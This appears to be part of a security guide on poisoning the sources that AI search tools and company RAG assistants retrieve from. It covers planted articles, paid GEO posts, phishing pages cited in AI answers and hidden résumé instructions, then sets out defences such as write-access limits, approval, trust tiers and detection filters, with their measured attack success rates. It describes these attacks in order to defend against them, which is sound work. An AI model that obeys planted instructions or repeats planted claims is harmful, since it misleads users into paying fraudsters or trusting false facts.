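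They repeated the experiment with ten more invented subjects, including a snack shop, a television programme, a theme park and a bookshop, and published three articles about each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one answer within a week. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the AI products seem to have misread. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited an article and 28.8% repeated a made-up detail. DeepSeek again cited nothing.

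Only the researchers had ever written about any of the ten subjects, so the results are good evidence about obscure subjects but weak evidence about popular ones. A supplier like Northgate falls in between. It has an official website, unlike an invented snack shop, but there may be so little else about it online that one false directory entry would be among the few pages a search could find.

The researchers deleted all the articles from their first experiment on day 11 and kept asking questions. Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the protocol on days 12 to 15, and several other products cited deleted articles at a low rate. In the ConfusedPilot tests, by contrast, Copilot stopped using deleted text within minutes. An operator that relies on someone else's search index may have to wait days for a correction to take effect.

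The paper does not claim that anyone can reliably change the answer to a question of their choice, and it did not test whether readers believed the false details. For ethical reasons, the researchers avoided health, finance and politics, where false answers could do the most harm. They wrote the questions themselves because real users' questions are private. The rates come from one round of tests in March and April 2026 and may change as the products do.

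### Fourteen dollars

Liu and colleagues also paid someone else to do the work. They found 13 companies offering generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of getting a client's name into AI answers, as search engine optimisation gets it into search results. The English-language companies advertised entry prices between $29 and $2,500 a month.

The researchers made up a medical-imaging technique, checked that neither the AI products nor ordinary search engines had any information on it, and paid a Chinese vendor $14 to promote it. The vendor confirmed the payment at 18:16, and by 18:44 it had put 13 posts on five sites. At 19:44 Doubao cited one of them and repeated made-up details that had not appeared in any answer before the purchase.

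The vendor's accounts had a history of posts about unrelated products. Four of the 13 posts were on Toutiao, whose follower requirement keeps new accounts from publishing articles. Barriers to new accounts therefore protect a site much less against someone who can hire an established account.

This was one purchase from one vendor, and the researchers checked for a citation in one AI product. It proves that the service exists and can work within an hour, but not how often clients get what they pay for. The vendors' own claims about their results remain unchecked.

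Companies that sell visibility in AI answers also produce some of the figures that people quote about AI search. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov cite an analysis of more than four billion citations in which Reddit was the most-cited site across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. Profound, which published the analysis, is on Liu and colleagues' list of such companies. In their own, far smaller count, Reddit came first on Google AI and Grok, but Wikipedia came first on ChatGPT and YouTube on Perplexity.

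### A blog that failed and a blog that worked

Another of Liu and colleagues' tests found that where a person publishes matters a great deal. They wrote a pair of articles about each of five little-known travel destinations, and put one on a site that AI search often cited and the other on a site that it rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. The researchers also hosted their own WordPress blog and gradually added posts until there were 40. A week later, no AI product had cited it.

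In an experiment reported in February 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a single article on his personal website that declared him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing an invented championship. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Germain said in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that the test began with a tip about how easily such tools could be manipulated. Many outlets retold the story, but they all rely on his own account, so their reports are evidence of only one test.

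The most likely reason for the different outcomes is competition. Probably no one else had ranked technology journalists by hot-dog eating, and Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's data showed no searches for the subject. The WordPress posts were about a real place that other people had already described. They also competed with the researchers' own article, which made conflicting claims about the place on a better-placed site. AI products therefore had better sources to cite than the blog.

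The two websites probably differed too. Search engines have probably already indexed a BBC reporter's personal site, which is a natural place to look for facts about him. They may take more than a week to find a little-known blog and rank its pages highly. Neither test changed one factor at a time, so these explanations are guesses.

Germain's result is a reason for operators not to rely on a block list of forums. His page was on an ordinary website with one owner, so blocking Reddit and Wikipedia would not have stopped it.

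### Abuse by criminals and advertisers

Criminals get their pages into AI answers. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск* ("Hackers Have Broken AI Search"), reports a test by the anti-fraud company Netcraft, which asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the login pages of banks and large shops. Of the 2,905 answers it collected, 1.7% contained a malicious address. One answer described a counterfeit of the American department store Kohl's website as the official site. In another, Copilot's first link was a phishing page that imitated the login page of the bank Wells Fargo.

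In Netcraft's 2025 test, the main problem was web addresses that the models had made up or that were no longer in use. By 2026 the assistants were recommending working sites that criminals controlled. Retrieval from the live web helps with invented addresses, but it also brings in pages that criminals have just put up. These were the criminals' own sites, so filtering out user-generated content would not have removed them. A company's assistant could avoid this danger by taking banks' web addresses from a list the company keeps.

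Antipov cites another Fudan study, which found that AI search filtered out 99.78% of ordinary attempts to cheat search rankings. The study also found that methods designed for AI search doubled the chance that manipulated text would reach the answer.

A false support number may be harder for the victim to spot than a false link, because the victim can't tell from a phone number who will answer. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov's questions included requests for the customer service numbers of Amazon and of Xfinity, Comcast's broadband service. But in their published examples for Xfinity, the planted text promoted an invented cancellation service instead of a number. The study did not test a planted number, though its results make it likely that one could reach an answer.

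In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community for people who experiment on their own bodies, had accused sellers of peptides and hormone treatments of posting disguised advertising so that chatbots would pick it up. The moderators can often recognise these posts as advertising, but they can't see how many chatbot answers the posts changed.

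Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov later used their simulation to estimate the risk. They adapted 460 questions from Reddit communities about supplements, most of them concerning substances that American regulators have not approved, and added text promoting a made-up compound. The agent received the text in 21.5% of the runs and named the compound in 10% of its reports. This rate was lower than on the other topics, partly because the questions were more varied and so less likely to lead to the same page.

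### What search companies and site moderators have done

Google's spam policies now list attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search as spam, alongside attempts to manipulate rankings. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May 2026 and reports that it applied existing rules without adding any. Google told the BBC much the same, according to India TV. India TV also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did not discuss their measures against spam.

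Google's penalties work better against fake shops than against forums, because Google can drop a counterfeit Kohl's site from its results and lose nothing, but it is very unlikely to drop Reddit over one planted comment. One of its rules forbids publishing on a well-ranked site mainly to borrow that site's ranking, but its examples of permitted content include forums and comment sections. The rule on link spam covers forum comments stuffed with links, but a 13-word recommendation needs no link. Google's policies apply only to Google Search, so they do not bind other companies whose products answer from the web.

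Moderators can act on a single comment, though they sometimes have to restrict honest users as well. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) reports that the moderators of r/biohackers banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy and moved those discussions into weekly threads. A few threads are easier to watch than hundreds, but a search engine can still return a weekly thread, and a planted comment in it would then appear beside text on the subject it targets.

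Moderation works better in some communities than in others. Corsi, Seger and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2024) found that Reddit communities with well-established rules and roles moderated themselves much more than others, and that some communities consistently upvoted material from unreliable sources. An operator who treats all of Reddit as one source will miss these differences.

Wikipedia has more controls than most public sites. Administrators can protect an article so that only established accounts can edit it, and every article has a public history of its changes. But anyone can edit most articles, and editors have to notice a false change before they can undo it. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that Wikipedia's editors, like Reddit's moderators, are seeing large amounts of promotional text from brands that want AI tools to mention them. One editor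 added hundreds of fake articles about Russian history to Chinese Wikipedia, and nobody noticed for more than a decade, until 2022. A page about a small supplier probably has fewer readers who know the subject than a page about Russian history does.

Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten AI search companies. The companies behind six products, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI, acknowledged the report and said they would consider it in future work. The researchers suggest limiting the share of citations that any one site can supply, giving less weight to very recent public posts, and looking for near-identical posts that appear on several sites at about the same time. They did not test these ideas. The last two might have worked against the 13 posts they bought for $14, which appeared within 28 minutes, with Doubao citing one of them an hour later. Giving new posts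 less weight would also delay genuine news, such as a customer's warning that fraudsters have taken over Northgate's phone line.

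## Limiting who can write to indexed sources

An assistant that searches only the documents the person asking may open will keep the payroll file out of a junior clerk's answers. But this check does not limit who can write the documents the clerk may open, so an administrator who relies on it could easily overestimate how well the index is protected.

### Why read permissions don't help

Read and write access are separate, and a company can manage one strictly while neglecting the other. A salary spreadsheet may have three readers and three writers, while an invoice mailbox has only a few readers but anyone can write to it by sending an email.

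*LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025), the best-known guidance, deals mostly with who can read an index. It comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. For access control, OWASP recommends partitioning the index so that one group of users cannot retrieve another group's data. Under a separate heading, it briefly advises operators to accept data only from trusted and verified sources and to audit the index for poisoning, but it doesn't explain how to decide which sources to trust.

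Limiting who can write to an indexed source can be hard, as one of OWASP's own examples shows. A job applicant hides instructions in a résumé as white text on a white background, and the screening system obeys them. A company can't accept résumés only from people it already trusts, so OWASP recommends tools that detect hidden text. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list on 3 August. The security vendor Invicti reports in its summary, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, that this entry fell from eighth place to ninth and its scope did not change.

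MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, has a similar gap. Its July 2026 release has one entry on controlling access to models and data and another on recording where data came from. It links both to the poisoning of training data but neither to RAG poisoning. The defences it does link to RAG poisoning include filters on retrieved text and test attacks by the operator's own team. In the entry on test attacks, added on 21 July, MITRE tells operators to use the results to improve source authorisation, provenance and control over indexing. These links are recent; a May 2026 copy of PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, showed no defence against RAG poisoning.

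The gap could also affect audits. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report*, which sets out a method for choosing and assessing security controls, builds on ATLAS and on standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An auditor who follows the links from the ATLAS entry on RAG poisoning will not reach the access-control entry.

Researchers have also measured control of reading more than control of writing. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 118 papers on protecting RAG systems into seven groups by what each paper measured. One group covers whether a system keeps users from retrieving documents they are not allowed to see, and another covers whether it resists planted text and other manipulation, but none covers who may write to the index. An operator will therefore find few measured success rates for the controls in this section. The argument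 for them is that a retriever cannot return a passage that never entered the index.

### Counting the effective writers

Let W(s) be the set of accounts that can add or change text in a source s, and let A be the accounts that can write to the index directly or change the ingestion settings. The effective writers of an index with n sources are

W = W(s₁) ∪ W(s₂) ∪ … ∪ W(sₙ) ∪ A

The union counts each person once, however many sources they can write to. If one source is open to everyone, everyone is an effective writer, no matter how carefully the company guards the others.

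Suppose Northgate's customer replaces its finance assistant with one for all 1,200 employees. The new index draws on five sources. Six people edit the policy site, which holds official procedures and the approved payment details for each supplier. All employees can edit the company wiki and save files to a shared drive, where 85 guests from suppliers and law firms can also save files. The support desk's tickets contain text from customers, and the invoice mailbox accepts email from anyone.

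If the company indexes all five sources, anyone can write to the index. If it drops the tickets and the mailbox, the remaining three sources have 6, 1,200 and 1,285 writers. The staff can write to more than one of these sources, so the total is 1,285 different people rather than 2,491.

The company can then stop indexing the drive and index a wiki page only after one of 40 approvers accepts it. Three service accounts, which software uses to log in, still write to the index. One copies the policy site, one copies the wiki, and one maintains the index. With the six policy editors and the 40 approvers, the total is 49 accounts if nobody holds two roles.

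| Sources in the index | Who controls what enters | Answers lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Anyone with an email account | None |
| Without tickets and mail | 1,285 people | How the support desk fixed a customer's fault last month; the delivery date that Northgate confirmed by email |
| Without the drive, and with approval for the wiki | 49 accounts | The notice period in Northgate's contract; a workaround that an engineer put on the wiki this morning |

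The last row counts the accounts that can approve what enters the index. All 1,200 staff are still effective writers, because any of them can write a wiki page that an approver then accepts. But a false page now has to get past a second person.

A careful auditor would also count the people who control those 49 accounts. If five engineers can read the service accounts' passwords and four administrators can add people to the group of approvers, the total rises to 58.

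Reducing the number of people who can write also leaves fewer accounts worth stealing. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n accounts is stolen that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 72% for 1,285 accounts and about 5% for 49. The 0.1% rate is invented, and the calculation understates the risk for the smaller group, because an attacker who knows who the approvers are will target them. Still, a company with more than a thousand writers should expect at least one of their accounts to be stolen at some point.

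### Choosing the sources

For each source, the operator should identify what information it has that no better-controlled source does. The mailbox adds nothing reliable to an answer about Northgate's account number, because the policy site has the approved one. But the mailbox may be the only record of what Northgate wrote on Tuesday about a late delivery.

Dropping a whole source from the index often removes more than necessary. A support ticket usually contains the customer's description of a problem and an employee's note on the solution. If the company indexes only the note, customers can no longer write to the index directly, and the assistant keeps most of what made the tickets useful. Some outside text may still get in, because employees can paste customers' words into their notes.

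Some sources have to stay open, as OWASP's résumé example shows. NVIDIA advises developers to sanitise any publicly writable source before ingestion and not to assume that internal pipelines are safe. Sanitising can remove hidden instructions but not plain false claims, so these sources also need limits on which answers they can affect. Trust tiers provide those limits.

Taking a source out of the index doesn't help if the assistant can still search it live, as Google's assistant for companies can. The operator has to disconnect the source from live search too. Settings that let a vendor add new kinds of source automatically should stay off, because each new kind can bring in writers nobody has counted. Keeping the list of sources secret is a poor substitute for these controls because, as MITRE notes, attackers can work out what a RAG system indexes from public documentation or by questioning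 the system.

### Narrower permissions for folders and accounts

Least privilege is the principle that each account should have only the access its work requires. Applying it to the shared drive would restore some of the lost answers. Staff mostly need signed contracts from the drive. If the company moves those to one folder that only four people in the legal department can change, and indexes no other part of the drive, the assistant can again find the notice period in Northgate's contract. This would raise the number of accounts that decide what enters the index from 49 to 53, whereas indexing the whole drive again would let in unreviewed text from all 1,200 staff and 85 guests.

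The operator has to check who can actually change the folder, since folders often inherit permissions from the drive that contains them. A link that lets anyone edit one file would undo the restriction for that file.

Service accounts also need limited write access. The account that copies the wiki needs to read the wiki and write to the wiki's part of the index, but not to edit wiki pages or write to the part that holds the policy site. With permissions set that way, someone who steals its password can plant text among the wiki passages but can't change the approved payment details.

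AI agents that write documents are easy to overlook when limiting write access. MITRE recommends giving agents only the permissions their tasks require. An agent that summarises the invoice mailbox can save its summaries in a space that the assistant does not index.

The accounts that can change the ingestion settings deserve the strictest control, because an administrator who adds a source can let thousands more people write to the index, while a wiki editor can add a page. The company could reasonably require two administrators to approve a new source before anyone connects it.

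Direct write access to the index matters even when the index is small and carefully written. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests an index of 60 rules for an experimental military system in which a language model directs drones and ground robots. The attacker could add rules but not change existing ones. Solanki and colleagues consider this realistic where an attacker has compromised the software that synchronises the rules, an operator is untrustworthy, or the attack comes through a supplier.

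The retriever returned three rules for each command. One planted rule, which sent every unit to the north gate, was among the three for 17 of the 20 commands tested. For the command "Secure all the gates", it scored 0.8436, while a genuine rule that keeps at least one unit at each gate scored 0.8315. With five planted rules, planted text took an average of 2.65 of the three places.

The attacker knew which embedding model the system used and what kinds of rules the index held. The 17 in 20 figure measures exposure, not how often the robots did the wrong thing. Still, a small index gave little protection once someone could write to it, as one would expect from the rule about the k-th best score. An index of 60 rules spread over many situations has few good competitors for any one command.

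### Approval and a waiting period

Approval before indexing keeps a new or changed page out of the index until a second person accepts it. Software teams already review code this way. GitHub, which hosts code, can block a change until a designated reviewer approves it. Schneider advises treating documents like code, and SharePoint can hold new files as pending until someone approves them. The operator should test with a harmless draft whether the ingestion software skips pending files, because a service account that can see drafts may copy them into the index.

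The approver's display should highlight what has changed, because someone rereading a three-page document could easily miss eight new digits. It should also show the text as the ingestion software extracts it, so that white text on a white background is visible. To check a fact such as an account number, the approver has to compare it with a record kept elsewhere or call Northgate on a telephone number the company already had.

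Approving edits takes time. If the wiki gets 300 edits a day and each takes five minutes to check, that is 25 hours of work a day, or about 38 minutes for each of the 40 approvers. People with that much to approve will probably start accepting pages without reading them. If only pages about payments, personnel, safety and security need approval, there might be 12 edits a day to check, which would take one hour in total. The other pages could still enter the index with a label that keeps them out of answers on those subjects.

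Requiring two approvers for the most sensitive pages protects against one dishonest or careless approver or one stolen account. At the invented theft rate of 0.1% per account per year, the chance that a thief gets at least one of 40 approvers' accounts in a year is 3.9%, and the chance of getting two or more is about 0.08%. The second figure is too low in practice because one phishing campaign can catch several people in the same department.

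A waiting period keeps new text out of the index for a fixed time. It needs no appointed reviewer and relies on ordinary readers to notice mistakes. If someone changes Northgate's number on the wiki, a colleague in finance may spot it within a day or two, and the company may also find out that the editor's account was stolen. Without the wait, a false document can reach an assistant's answers in little more than a minute, as happened with Copilot in the ConfusedPilot tests. The wait achieves little on a page that nobody opens, because no reader will notice an error before the wait ends.

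Some changes are too urgent to wait, such as a warning that criminals have taken over a supplier's email. An approver can let these through early, but only after checking them by telephone, since fraudsters also often claim that a change is urgent.

### Snapshots, version history and signatures

Approval covers only the text the approver read. If the ingestion software copies the live page every night, an employee can submit a harmless page on Monday, get it approved, and add the false account number on Tuesday. MITRE describes the same trick with AI software, in which someone publishes a useful component, waits for people to adopt it, and then releases a harmful update. It notes that people often examine a component most closely when they first consider it.

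The remedy is to approve a specific version of a page, so that approval doesn't extend to later edits. When the approver accepts a text, the software stores a fixed copy and computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It keeps the hash in a list that authors can't edit. Before indexing, the ingestion software computes the hash of the current page and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the index keeps the last approved version until someone approves the new one. MITRE recommends this kind of check for files used in AI systems.

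An operator who has a complete list of approved versions can find unapproved text in the index by comparing hashes, without judging whether the text is true or looks suspicious. Solanki and colleagues used a similar comparison to score their experiment, in which a second language model counted any retrieved rule missing from the verified set as planted.

Snapshots add delay. If the company takes one weekly and accepts only changes that are at least three days old, a change takes three to ten days to reach the assistant, or 6.5 days on average. A daily snapshot with the same waiting period cuts the delay to between three and four days. Most of the benefit comes from using a fixed version, so the company has little reason to take snapshots weekly unless approvers work in weekly batches.

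The company should keep old versions as well as the current one. MITRE recommends recording the source of every update, preserving known good versions and rolling back suspicious records, although it gives this advice for the memory of AI agents, not for document indexes. Schneider recommends recording all changes in a log that nobody can alter. Both measures help an operator who discovers planted text find out when it arrived and what else the same account wrote.

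Provenance, the record of where a passage came from and who wrote it when, is useful only if an attacker can't forge it. To help prevent forgery, the source system can digitally sign each document with a secret key, and the ingestion software can use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and the text unchanged. Many companies' email already carries such a signature from the sender's domain. The invoice mailbox can use it to reject a message forged to look as if it came from Northgate's domain.

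A valid signature shows who issued a text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true. If a criminal breaks into a mailbox at Northgate and sends new bank details from there, the signature will be valid. If a clerk copies a false number from an email to the wiki, the wiki's signature will also be valid.

The software also has to store provenance apart from the text. MITRE describes an attack in which a planted document contains a fake second document, with its own title, author and date. A model that reads the passage may mistake the inner document for a separate search result. If the operator's prompt puts the author's name above each passage, an attacker can write "Finance Department" above the inner document in the same way.

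### Trust tiers

The controls so far decide whether a text enters the index at all. Trust tiers decide which answers it can affect. Each passage gets a label for how closely the company controls writing to its source, and each kind of question draws only on certain labels. For Northgate's customer, the rules might look like this:

| Tier | Sources | Questions it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy site | All questions, and the only source for payments and bank details |
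| 2 | Approved wiki pages, signed contracts | All questions except payments and bank details |
| 3 | Other wiki pages, support desk's notes | General how-to questions |
| 4 | Outside email | The recipient's own questions about correspondence |

When the clerk asks for Northgate's account number, the retriever searches only the policy site. It can't return a planted email, however well the email matches the question, because it never compares the two. In the terms used earlier, the model reads E(Q; D₁), where D₁ contains only tier 1 passages, so planted text has to be in D₁ to be retrieved. For payment questions, the only accounts that can plant text are then those of the six policy editors and any service accounts that can write to that part of the index.

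Giving trusted passages a higher score protects less than excluding the others. Suppose the policy page scores 0.79 for the clerk's question, a planted email scores 0.85, and the software adds 0.05 to tier 1 passages. The policy page, now at 0.84, still ranks below the email. A larger bonus would put the policy page first, but the email could easily still be among the five passages that the model reads.

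The software should select the tier before it ranks passages. If it takes the five best passages from the whole index and then discards those from the wrong tier, an attacker who fills all five places with email leaves the model with no passages to answer from.

An operator can build tiers with separate indexes or with labels in a shared one. Schneider discusses this choice for keeping different customers' data apart. Many vector databases, the products that store embeddings, offer partitions and label filters but typically leave the application to apply them, so every query has to carry the right filter. If one feature of the assistant omits the filter, the clerk could be exposed to everything in the index. Separate indexes cost more and are more work to run, but a missing filter can't mix them, and the service account for email needs no access to the payments index. A company could sensibly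 use a separate index for payments and labels for the rest.

Graph-based systems need a separate graph for each tier, because labels on passages don't cover the descriptions these systems generate during ingestion. Unapproved text got through this way in the master's thesis on building rules.

The system also has to recognize which questions are about payments. A clerk might ask "Where do I send the money for last week's boxes?" without mentioning a bank or an account. If a model sorts the questions, it will misclassify some, so it is safer to answer from tier 1 whenever the sorting is uncertain. For an agent that searches several times, the software should set the tier from the clerk's original question and keep it for every later search. Otherwise, a passage retrieved early on might prompt the agent to search email.

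Outside mail has the narrowest rule in the table. Each email can be used only to answer its recipient's questions about correspondence. This is one case where read permissions help against planted text, because they limit how many people it can mislead. To affect all 1,200 employees, an attacker would have to email all of them, which spam filters are more likely to notice than a single email. The rule doesn't protect the recipient, as the EchoLeak attack on Copilot showed with a single message. Everyone in the finance department also counts as a recipient of mail sent to a shared invoice mailbox, so the main protection there is the exclusion of email from payment answers.

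### What stays open

People with legitimate write access can still plant text. OWASP lists insiders among the origins of poisoned data, and a dishonest policy editor is better placed to do this than any outsider because the assistant treats the policy site as the highest authority. The company can require a second editor for changes to payment details, ideally from another department. This makes fraud harder, but two people could still commit it together. A log of who made each change may deter some insiders.

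A thief with an approver's password can do everything the approver can. Two-step login, a short list of approvers and a second approver all reduce this risk. The thief may still wait for a busy day and submit a page that looks like any other.

Approvers will also accept harmful edits that seem reasonable. They can check an account number, but someone could instead edit a procedure to let suppliers confirm new bank details by replying to an email. The edit contains no wrong fact and looks like a sensible simplification, and an approver may not remember why the company used to require a telephone call. The assistant will then give the weaker procedure to everyone who asks. Comparing the page with another record doesn't help unless somebody owns the procedure and must approve changes to it.

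No study cited here measures how often approvers catch planted text. The automated checks in the next section may catch some of what approvers miss.

### The cost of a stale and incomplete index

The strongest argument against these limits is that they remove the reason for using retrieval. Companies build these assistants so that new information is available at once and staff don't have to search five systems. If the index leaves out email, tickets and most of the drive, and is updated days late, the assistant will often have no answer or an outdated one. Staff may then go back to searching by hand or paste documents into an AI product that the company doesn't control.

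Removing honest documents from the index can also make an attack easier, because planted text then has fewer good passages to outrank. If the company stops indexing the drive, for example, it loses contracts that mention Northgate's real account number. A company that removes sources therefore also needs to limit who can write to the remaining ones. Otherwise, the company in this example could be left with a sparse index and more than a thousand writers.

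Lost answers are hard to weigh against the risk of attack because nobody knows how common the attacks are. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* found no figure for how often poisoning happens in the analyst reports and surveys it checked. Vectra AI, which sells security products, still argues that security teams have more influence over who can write than over the planted text itself.

The operator can still compare, for each subject, the harm from outdated information with the harm from planted information. If Northgate really changes banks and the assistant gives the old account number for a week, a payment may bounce or arrive late. If the assistant gives a criminal's number, the money may be gone. A delay of several days is clearly worth accepting for bank details. For a fault in the company's network, a workaround that arrives three days late is useless, and a false one will probably be found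 out as soon as someone tries it, so pages about network faults can enter the index within minutes, in a low tier.

The objection is therefore a good argument against applying the strictest controls to everything, but a much weaker one against applying them to the few subjects where a wrong answer would do serious harm, since those subjects also tend to have an official source that rarely changes.

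When the approved sources don't cover a question, the assistant can tell the clerk that the policy site has nothing on the subject and show links to emails that might help, with each sender's address, without passing the emails' text to the model. The clerk then reads a stranger's email knowing that it came from a stranger.

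## Detecting planted passages and limiting their effect

Even when an index's effective writers are cut to a few dozen accounts, a dishonest editor or someone with an approver's stolen password can still submit a false page. Other defences check the text itself, regardless of who wrote it. They can run when a passage enters the index, after the retriever has chosen the top-k, or while the model generates its answer. Each relies on a particular difference between planted and honest text, so an attacker who avoids that difference gets past it.

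### Checks before a passage enters the index

A wording check looks for text that people don't normally write. A language model estimates how likely each token is, given the tokens before it, and the software combines the estimates into a number called perplexity:

perplexity(T) = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens in the passage T, and p is the probability that the model gives to token wᵢ. The perplexity would be 20 if every token had a probability of 1/20, and 500 if every token had a probability of 1/500. The software rejects any passage whose perplexity is above a limit that the operator sets.

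A perplexity limit should catch many passages that an attacker has tuned word by word to raise the retriever's score, like the unnatural ones that Zhong and colleagues inserted in 2023. Fluent false text passes, because perplexity measures only how predictable the wording is. For example, "Northgate's account number is 4471 3358" and "Northgate's account number is 4471 9902" differ in only four digits, and a model that has never seen either number will give them about the same perplexity.

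Recent attackers usually have a language model write their planted text, which makes it more predictable than much of what employees write. A hurried note such as "NG inv 2217 pd, chk w/ Priya" would be far less predictable than a polished false paragraph, so a strict limit on unpredictable text would remove honest notes first. The Cornell Tech researchers found the same problem with public comments.

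A duplicate check compares each new passage with those in the index. The simplest version compares hashes and finds only exact copies, so an attacker can avoid it by wording each text differently. Comparing embeddings also finds passages that say nearly the same thing. This helps when an attacker plants five texts for one question, but a single planted document has no other planted copy to match. Legitimate documents can also resemble one another. Northgate's monthly invoices, for example, probably differ only in dates and amounts.

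Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) judge in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that neither perplexity limits nor duplicate removal reliably keeps planted text away from the model. More elaborate detectors can also fail. Liu and colleagues report in their survey of 118 defence papers that one such detector missed up to about 96% of planted documents when attackers tuned their texts to the retriever.

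The software can also check whether a passage matches too many questions. It runs a large sample of past questions through the retriever and counts how often each passage reaches the top-k. With M questions and n passages, the average count is M × k / n. For 4,000 questions, a top-k of five and 20,000 passages, the average is one. A passage tuned to match questions of every kind might appear hundreds of times, and the operator could withhold it until someone has read it. This check needs the retriever but no language model, so it takes little compute.

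Flagging passages that are retrieved for many different questions works best against attackers who want one text to affect many answers, for example to make the assistant refuse everything. Each text in *UniC-RAG* covers only about 20 questions, so it could be hard to distinguish from a popular page on holiday rules. A text planted for one question would go undetected, because it is rarely retrieved for any other.

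### FilterRAG and the density of matching words

After retrieval, the software has both the question and the passages, so it can look for passages that fit the question suspiciously well. Edemacu and colleagues reasoned that words from the question and the attacker's answer would make up an unusually large share of PoisonedRAG's short texts, and built a filter, FilterRAG, to measure that share.

The filter retrieves more texts than the answering model will read. A small language model answers the question from each text separately. The software then finds the words in the text that resemble a word in the question or in that answer, counting two words as alike if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.6. The score is

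density = occurrences of matching words in the text / number of different words in the text

By default, the filter discards any text that scores 0.2 or more, and the answering model reads the best of the rest.

Suppose an email planted for the clerk's question has 24 different words, and words that match the question or the false number occur seven times. Its density is 7/24, or 0.29, so the filter discards it. A contract passage with 130 different words and nine matching occurrences scores 0.07 and stays. But a supplier page containing only "Northgate's account number is 4471 3358" scores close to 1, so the filter would also discard the clearest genuine source in the index.

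Edemacu and colleagues tested the filter on PoisonedRAG's three question collections. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the fixed limit with a small trained classifier that also uses perplexity and two other measures. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, then the share of right answers, when GPT-4 wrote the answers and the attacker knew nothing about the retriever.

| Condition | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Natural Questions |
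|---|---|---|---|
| No planted text | 9.0% / 90.8% | 5.0% / 85.1% | 2.0% / 83.3% |
| Planted text, no filter | 90.0% / 0.0% | 82.4% / 17.3% | 87.0% / 11.9% |
| Planted text, FilterRAG | 9.0% / 87.0% | 9.0% / 84.0% | 3.0% / 81.8% |
| Planted text, ML-FilterRAG | 9.1% / 90.5% | 6.0% / 84.9% | 3.0% / 81.0% |

With either filter, the system did almost as well as one with no planted text. The test was easier than a real attack, however, because the researchers gave the filter two planted and two clean texts for every question and then gave the model two of the four, so there were always enough clean texts. Without the filter, planted text made up between 82.5% and 100% of what the model read, so the filtered and unfiltered results do not start from the same mixture. In a real attack with five planted texts for one question, all four retrieved texts might be planted, and the filter would have no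 clean text to pass on.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of 0.2 as the limit. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, a limit of 0.1 cut the attack success rate to 5% but lowered accuracy to 62.4%. The attack succeeded 20% of the time at 0.3 and 54% at 0.5. The researchers could compare these limits because they knew which texts were planted, which an operator usually doesn't know. The best limit may differ from one index to another.

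ML-FilterRAG uses a classifier, so no one has to choose a limit, but the classifier was trained on planted texts that GPT-4o wrote to imitate PoisonedRAG's. Edemacu and colleagues tested neither version against any other attack. An attacker who knew about the density score could lower it by writing a longer text, and Confundo's planted texts are already part of longer documents.

Filtering takes one call to the small model for every retrieved text, plus the word comparisons. Using an older small model, LLaMA-2 instead of LLaMA-3, raised FilterRAG's attack success rate on MS-MARCO from 9% to 15%. The loss of accuracy depends on the model that writes the answers. With LLaMA-3 writing the answers on HotpotQA, ML-FilterRAG's accuracy was 54.1%, compared with 66.5% for the clean system, although the paper's conclusion reports a gap of no more than 0.2%.

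### TrustRAG and passages that look alike

TrustRAG clusters the retrieved passages by their embeddings to find and discard suspicious ones, because texts that one attacker wrote for one question tend to resemble each other. This step needs only embeddings. In the second step, the language model compares the remaining passages with its own knowledge, which adds computation.

A single planted text can't form a cluster by itself, but genuine passages may well form one. If the wiki, a contract and an invoice all give Northgate's real account number, they may be as similar to each other as three planted texts. This may be why, in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, TrustRAG often discarded all five passages even when none was planted.

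In that benchmark, TrustRAG stopped most PoisonedRAG attacks on Natural Questions. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared TrustRAG with a new defence and found that TrustRAG gave almost no benefit. The study used Confundo-style planted text, which survives reranking and rewording, and counted an attack as successful only if the reply endorsed the false claim. Averaged over five sets of questions, the attack succeeded 27.5% of the time with no defence and 26.0% with TrustRAG. TrustRAG also refused 27% of questions when there was no attack and 12% when there was, so it refused honest users more often than it stopped attacks.

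The number of planted texts could explain part of the difference, but it is hard to say how many Yu and colleagues used. They describe their standard attack as one planted document per question, but report that the system retrieved an average of 151 planted documents for each set of about 50 questions, or about three per question. The two tests also used different models and attacks, and researchers have little reason to tune a rival's method. TrustRAG also reduced endorsements of the false answer in Dahal and Xiong's test, which used one planted text per question, so its second step can help where clustering can't, at least on public facts that the model may already know.

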